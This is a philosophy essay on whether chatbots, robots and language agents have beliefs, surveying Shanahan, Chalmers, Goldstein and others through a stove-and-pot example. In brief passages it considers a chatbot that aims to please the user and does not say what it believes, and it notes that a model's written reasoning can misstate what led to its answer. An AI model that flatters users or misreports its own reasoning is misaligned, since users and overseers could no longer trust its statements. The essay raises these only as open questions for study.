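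People sometimes can't check what they are told either. If a man tells his sister over the phone that his pot is full, we still say she believes him, even though she can't see the pot. Shanahan replies that his condition does not apply to beliefs one at a time. A believer needs some general ability to revise its beliefs in the light of evidence, and the sister has one. This is a good reply, but it means that a chatbot's inability to check one pot does not show that it has no beliefs.

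A chatbot with search can check some things. If it says that Rwanda is north of Uganda, it can find the mistake in an encyclopedia and correct it without the user's help. It can't look up what is in this pot, although it might find out how long a litre of water takes to boil away and conclude that the pot must be dry by now. Shanahan also imagines a system that regularly consults a reliable website and edits its model to match. He finds talk of belief more compelling for such a system, but only for the system as a whole, since the model inside it still just predicts words.

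A photograph may not help much, because a picture taken from the side doesn't show what is in the pot. A model might also say "full" because it has learned that pots on lit stoves usually contain water. In Shanahan's version, a model reports a dog because the picture contains a kennel. He calls the link between such a picture and the model's words mere correlation, whereas the link between the world and our own words is causal. That is too strong, because the picture does cause the words, even if only through the kennel. But the model can't look behind the kennel to check whether a dog is there.

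A robot with a camera can roll up to the stove, look into the pot and change its answer to "empty" without anyone telling it to. Shanahan is cautious about attributing beliefs even to robots. He discusses SayCan, a 2022 robot system in which a language model scored possible actions for usefulness and a separate module scored them for feasibility. Suppose the robot has to clean up a spill and there is no sponge in the room. The language model gives "fetch a sponge" 0.6 and "fetch a cloth" 0.3, and the other module gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the cloth, so the robot fetches the cloth. It acts as if there were no sponge, although the language model ranked the sponge first and has no information about the room. Any belief that there is no sponge would therefore belong to the robot rather than to the language model.

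In many newer robots, a single network handles both pictures and words, so the information about the sponge would be in that network's activity. The robot would still need its camera and wheels to detect its error.

### Three theories of belief

Shanahan deliberately avoids adopting a theory of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss several, which fall into three main groups.

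*Representationalism* is the view that believing the pot is full means having an inner state that represents it as full and plays the right causal role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required such states to be true or false, to have effects, and to follow the generalisations of common sense fairly closely. For example, someone who wants to cook pasta and believes the pot is full will not carry it to the tap. In a robot, the state might be a pattern of activity in the network or a sentence in a memory file.

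Finding this state does not settle who has the belief. A woman's belief about the pot may depend on cells in one part of her brain, but she holds the belief, not the cells. Similarly, a representationalist can find a state inside the network and say that the robot has the belief, because the state gets its role from what the robot does. In a bare model, the same pattern of activity would only affect a list of probabilities. Some representationalists might consider that role enough, since a paralysed person can have beliefs without acting on them.

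*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe a pot is full is to be disposed to act as if it were. In Robert Stalnaker's version, a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, and it needs no particular inner state. A robot that wants to cook pasta and believes the pot is full will light the stove, add the pasta and warn people not to knock the handle. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so in his version a robot without experience could be at most a borderline believer.

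For a dispositionalist, the believer is whatever does the acting, which seems to be the robot. Someone who credits the network with the belief can say that the network has a disposition too, just as the fragile glass does, because it would make a robot light the stove if installed in one. But the network's disposition is to produce certain signals, and whether those signals light the stove or turn on the tap depends on how an engineer has connected the motors. The disposition to act as if the pot were full therefore belongs more naturally to the robot.

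*Interpretationism* is the view that something has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett holds that anything we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is a believer in the full sense. An observer who sees the robot look into the pot and pick it up can assume that it wants to cook and believes the pot is empty, and so predict that it will go to the tap. Predicting this from the voltages in its motors would be much harder. A thermometer also responds to the world, but a simple physical explanation works just as well for it, so an interpretationist need not count it as a believer. An interpretationist cannot say in advance how large a believer is. It could be the robot, or even a team of robots if they share everything they find out.

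The chatbot without a camera is a harder case for all three theories. Suppose the user says that the pot is full and ten messages later asks what would happen if a child pulled the handle. If the chatbot warns about spilling water, a representationalist can look for the state that carried the information forward, and a dispositionalist can count the warning as one action that fits the belief. An interpretationist asks whether "it believes the pot is full" predicts the replies better than "it goes along with whatever the user says". The user could test this by hinting that the pot is empty and seeing whether the chatbot points out the contradiction.

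Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly all these theories allow beliefs in *language agents*, systems in which a language model reads and writes files of observations, goals and plans. Their main examples are the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's belief with a sentence in its memory file.

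Smallville gives a strong reason not to treat the network as the believer. All the agents used the same language model, but only one agent's file mentioned the party at the start. If the model were the believer, it would have both known and not known about the party. It makes more sense to say that one agent knew and the others didn't. This counts the file as part of the agent. Anyone who identifies the agent with the network has to treat the file like Otto's notebook.

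### What the belief is about

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes just like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth each look into a pot and say "It's full of water". The woman's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ, although everything seems the same to them and they may know nothing about chemistry. *Content externalism* is the general view that what a mental state is about depends partly on its links to the world. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if this view is right, it probably applies to AI systems too. Two robots with identical networks, one on each planet, would then have beliefs about different liquids.

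The robot's belief can depend on things outside the robot without either the belief or the robot extending as far as the pot. Donald Davidson's comparison with sunburn shows why. Two people may have identical patches of red skin, one from the sun and the other from a lamp. Only the first has sunburn, because the sun, 150 million kilometres away, caused his red patch, but the burn is still on his skin. Likewise, a state inside the robot can be about water because of its links to water, while both the state and the robot stay where they are.

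Putnam's doubles behave alike, since both reach for the pot when they are thirsty, but Otto and Twin Otto go to different streets because their notebooks differ. Clark and Chalmers relied on the notebook's active role in guiding behavior and distinguished their view from Putnam's for that reason. A person can therefore accept Putnam's argument and still think that all believing happens inside the head.

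Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that externalism need not rule out beliefs about water in a network that has only processed text, because the link to water may be long. Water causes people to write about water, and their writing shapes the network. There is a similar dispute about names. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that names in a chatbot's output refer to people and places through chains of communication that run back through its training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the chatbot is connected to these chains, but argues that its sentences can still be true or false. Even if Koch is right, such chains would connect the chatbot to water in general and to places such as Burundi, but it would still need the user's message or a camera to connect it to a particular pot on a stove.

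### Inner states that need a world

Piccinini (2022) argues in *Situated Neural Representations* that the situated view and the idea of inner representations depend on each other, though they can seem to conflict and partly did in the case of Pengi and Beer's agent. He says that brains do work with representations, but that these get their content from continual interaction between the nervous system, the body and the environment. He takes no side on whether cognition extends beyond the skull.

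Like Adams and Aizawa, he starts from the fact that words get their meaning from the people who use them. Brain states can't all get their meaning from another user, or the chain of users would never end. They must also be able to be wrong, as when someone mistakes a horse for a cow in poor light, and they must stand for the horse or the cow, not the pattern of light on the retina.

For Piccinini, the relevant representations are models that the system has the function of building and using. A robot's model of the kitchen would need four features:

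- Its structure partly matches the kitchen's. If the pot is between the sink and the fridge, for example, the model places it there.
- Signals from the kitchen activate it.
- It can guide what the robot does in the kitchen.
- It can still guide the robot when the signals stop, for instance when the robot turns away to fetch the pasta.

Feedback helps determine what the model represents. A robot that only had to say whether a pot was "full" or "empty" might have a state that responds to any shiny surface, including the bare steel at the bottom of an empty pot. If the robot also has to cook, mistaking steel for water will ruin the pasta, and a robot that learns from the result can come to tell them apart. A network trained on recordings that included such failures could learn the same distinction, but it would not be correcting its own mistakes.

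Piccinini derives functions from the goals of living things, such as survival, so his account overlaps with the enactive idea of sense-making. But he also gives functions to the artifacts that living things build and use, so a robot's model could apparently have a function that depends on the goals of the people the robot cooks for. His account covers the kind of model that lets an animal find its way around. He does not claim to explain belief, and he leaves states with the full content of a sentence, such as "the pot is full", for another project.

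### A split verdict

In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein use "mind" to mean beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether the models have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

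1. *The state carries information.* Probes could tell from Othello-GPT's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.
2. *The state has effects.* When Li and colleagues altered the activity to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board.
3. *The state supports sensible reasoning.* The network could also predict moves on boards that no legal game could produce.
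4. *The state's structure matches what it represents.* The evidence here comes from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. After seeing the numerical codes for some shades of red, it could work out the codes for shades of blue, so it had some grasp of how colours are related.
5. *Some process selected the state for its usefulness.* Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps helpful traits.

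This is evidence against Shanahan's claim that a bare model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth, since Othello-GPT's inner state changes when the board does. But the network can work out the true state of the board from the text alone because the moves completely determine it, whereas no text completely determines what is in a pot. The network may also be less systematic than the probes suggest, because other researchers found that it relies partly on many narrow rules.

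Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question about action open. As evidence for belief and desire, they cite agents that write software by dividing a job into parts, running tests and changing the plan when a test fails. As evidence against them, they say that the goals come from the user's instructions, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training produces only shallow habits, which the wording of a prompt can change. The memory objection is weaker for products that save notes between sessions.

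They think instability is probably the most serious threat. A small change in wording can change what a chatbot says, as it did for the facts in OLMo. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that the pot is full and another that it is empty. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent evidence, because otherwise one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

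Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that one has a belief only if one could change it in response to strong evidence. A chatbot seems to fail this test because its weights are fixed. They reply that the activity in the network changes as the conversation continues, so a model could have active beliefs even if what it stores in its weights doesn't qualify. Oddly, a chatbot could then believe that the pot is full because a user has just said so, while the facts stored in its weights, which people are most inclined to call its knowledge, would not be beliefs.

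They conclude that language models have robust representations, but that it is not yet clear whether the models have beliefs and desires. They expect representationalists to find this question easier to settle, because researchers can examine every part of a network. *AI Wellbeing*, which Goldstein also co-wrote, attributes beliefs more confidently, but to agents whose software gives them written goals and memories to act on.

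### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the pot is full or wanting it to be. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "pot" and "full" might be active in a robot whether it believes the pot is full, wants to fill it, or is only considering what would happen if it were.

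His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a program that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. A log for the robot might include these entries:

- Goal: the pot is full.
- Judgement, with probability 0.9: the pot is empty.
- Goal: I carry the pot to the tap.

No existing method can produce such a log reliably. A truth probe can only test propositions that researchers have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity down into a few active features out of millions. It can find concepts that researchers didn't specify, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but it doesn't show how they combine into a thought. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

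Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds by defining attitudes broadly. Even a thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and aim at 70, whether or not it believes anything. On externalism, a log would have to reflect the system's surroundings, since nobody could tell from the network alone whether the robot's log should mention H₂O or XYZ. One of his solutions is to log only *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. The entry would then read something like "the clear liquid around here", and would be the same for the robots on Earth and Twin Earth.

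The engineers would still have to decide what counts as inside the chatbot. If a chatbot's harness has saved the note "the pot is full", a log of only the network's activity will contain nothing about the pot until the network reads the note.

### Model, machine or conversation

In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what a chatbot user is talking to. One candidate is the model in the abstract, which a company can run on thousands of computers at once. Another is a running instance of the model on particular hardware. He prefers a third, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

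Attributing beliefs to each conversation, rather than to the model, helps when two users have different pots. If one says that her pot is full and the other says that his is empty, the model would have to keep track of both, whereas each conversation has a consistent view of one pot. The hardware is a poor candidate for holding the beliefs because one machine may process both conversations, and a company can move either of them to another machine between messages without the user noticing.

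But conversations are harder to count than people. A user can edit an earlier message and continue from there, which leaves two conversations with the same beginning. If the company replaces the model halfway through, the transcript remains but the character of the replies may change. And if a chatbot saves notes that all of a user's conversations can draw on, the natural unit may be the account rather than the conversation. Interpretationists can accept this, since the best unit for explaining behaviour can vary from case to case. It may be a bigger problem for representationalists who want to know where one believer stops and another starts.

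The user may also be talking to a character. If someone asks a chatbot to play a pirate who thinks the pot is full of gold, the pirate believes it only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. The conversation also shows that this is a game, and the chatbot will usually drop the pirate's opinion if the user asks a serious question about the pot. Shanahan suggests that people can talk about beliefs more freely if they treat a chatbot's behaviour as role play, but this leaves open whether anything is playing the role and has beliefs of its own.

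Chalmers says that chatbots have *quasi-beliefs*, meaning roughly that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had the corresponding beliefs. The term lets people discuss what a chatbot will do without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. He points out that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that often turned users' statements back into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. He thinks ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree.

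Someone who only wants to predict whether a chatbot will say to add water can work with quasi-beliefs and leave open whether they are real beliefs. Someone who accuses it of lying has to settle that question, because lying requires saying something one believes to be false. A thoroughgoing interpretationist sees almost no difference between quasi-beliefs and beliefs, because on that view a quasi-belief is a belief if the interpretation explains the behaviour better than anything else does.

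### What a careful speaker would say

Some everyday sentences survive on more of these theories than others.

| | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The network knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" | Perhaps, if predicting words is enough of a role for the stored state | Usually not, because the network alone does not act | Only if belief is the best explanation of its word probabilities |
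| "The model believes the pot is full", after a user has said so | Perhaps, if an inner state carries the information through this conversation | Perhaps, if enough of its replies fit | Perhaps, if belief predicts the replies better than a habit of agreeing |
| "The robot believes the pot is empty", after it has looked | Yes, if what it saw leaves a state that guides it | Yes, unless belief requires experience | Yes, if it goes on to act accordingly |

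Shanahan considers it harmless to say casually that a phone "thinks" its owner is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously enough to ask the phone to try harder. People do ask chatbots to try harder, and it sometimes works, so with chatbots it is easier to forget that "thinks" may be only a figure of speech.

When accuracy matters, a speaker can replace "the network knows" with "the network stores information about Rwanda's neighbours", and add which kinds of question elicit it. "The model believes" is often unclear because "model" can mean the weights, the product or the current conversation. A speaker can more safely say "in this conversation, the chatbot is treating the pot as full because the user said it was". For the robot, "it looked into the pot and now treats it as empty" is about as short as the original sentence. A cook who hears either version also learns whether anything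 has checked the pot.
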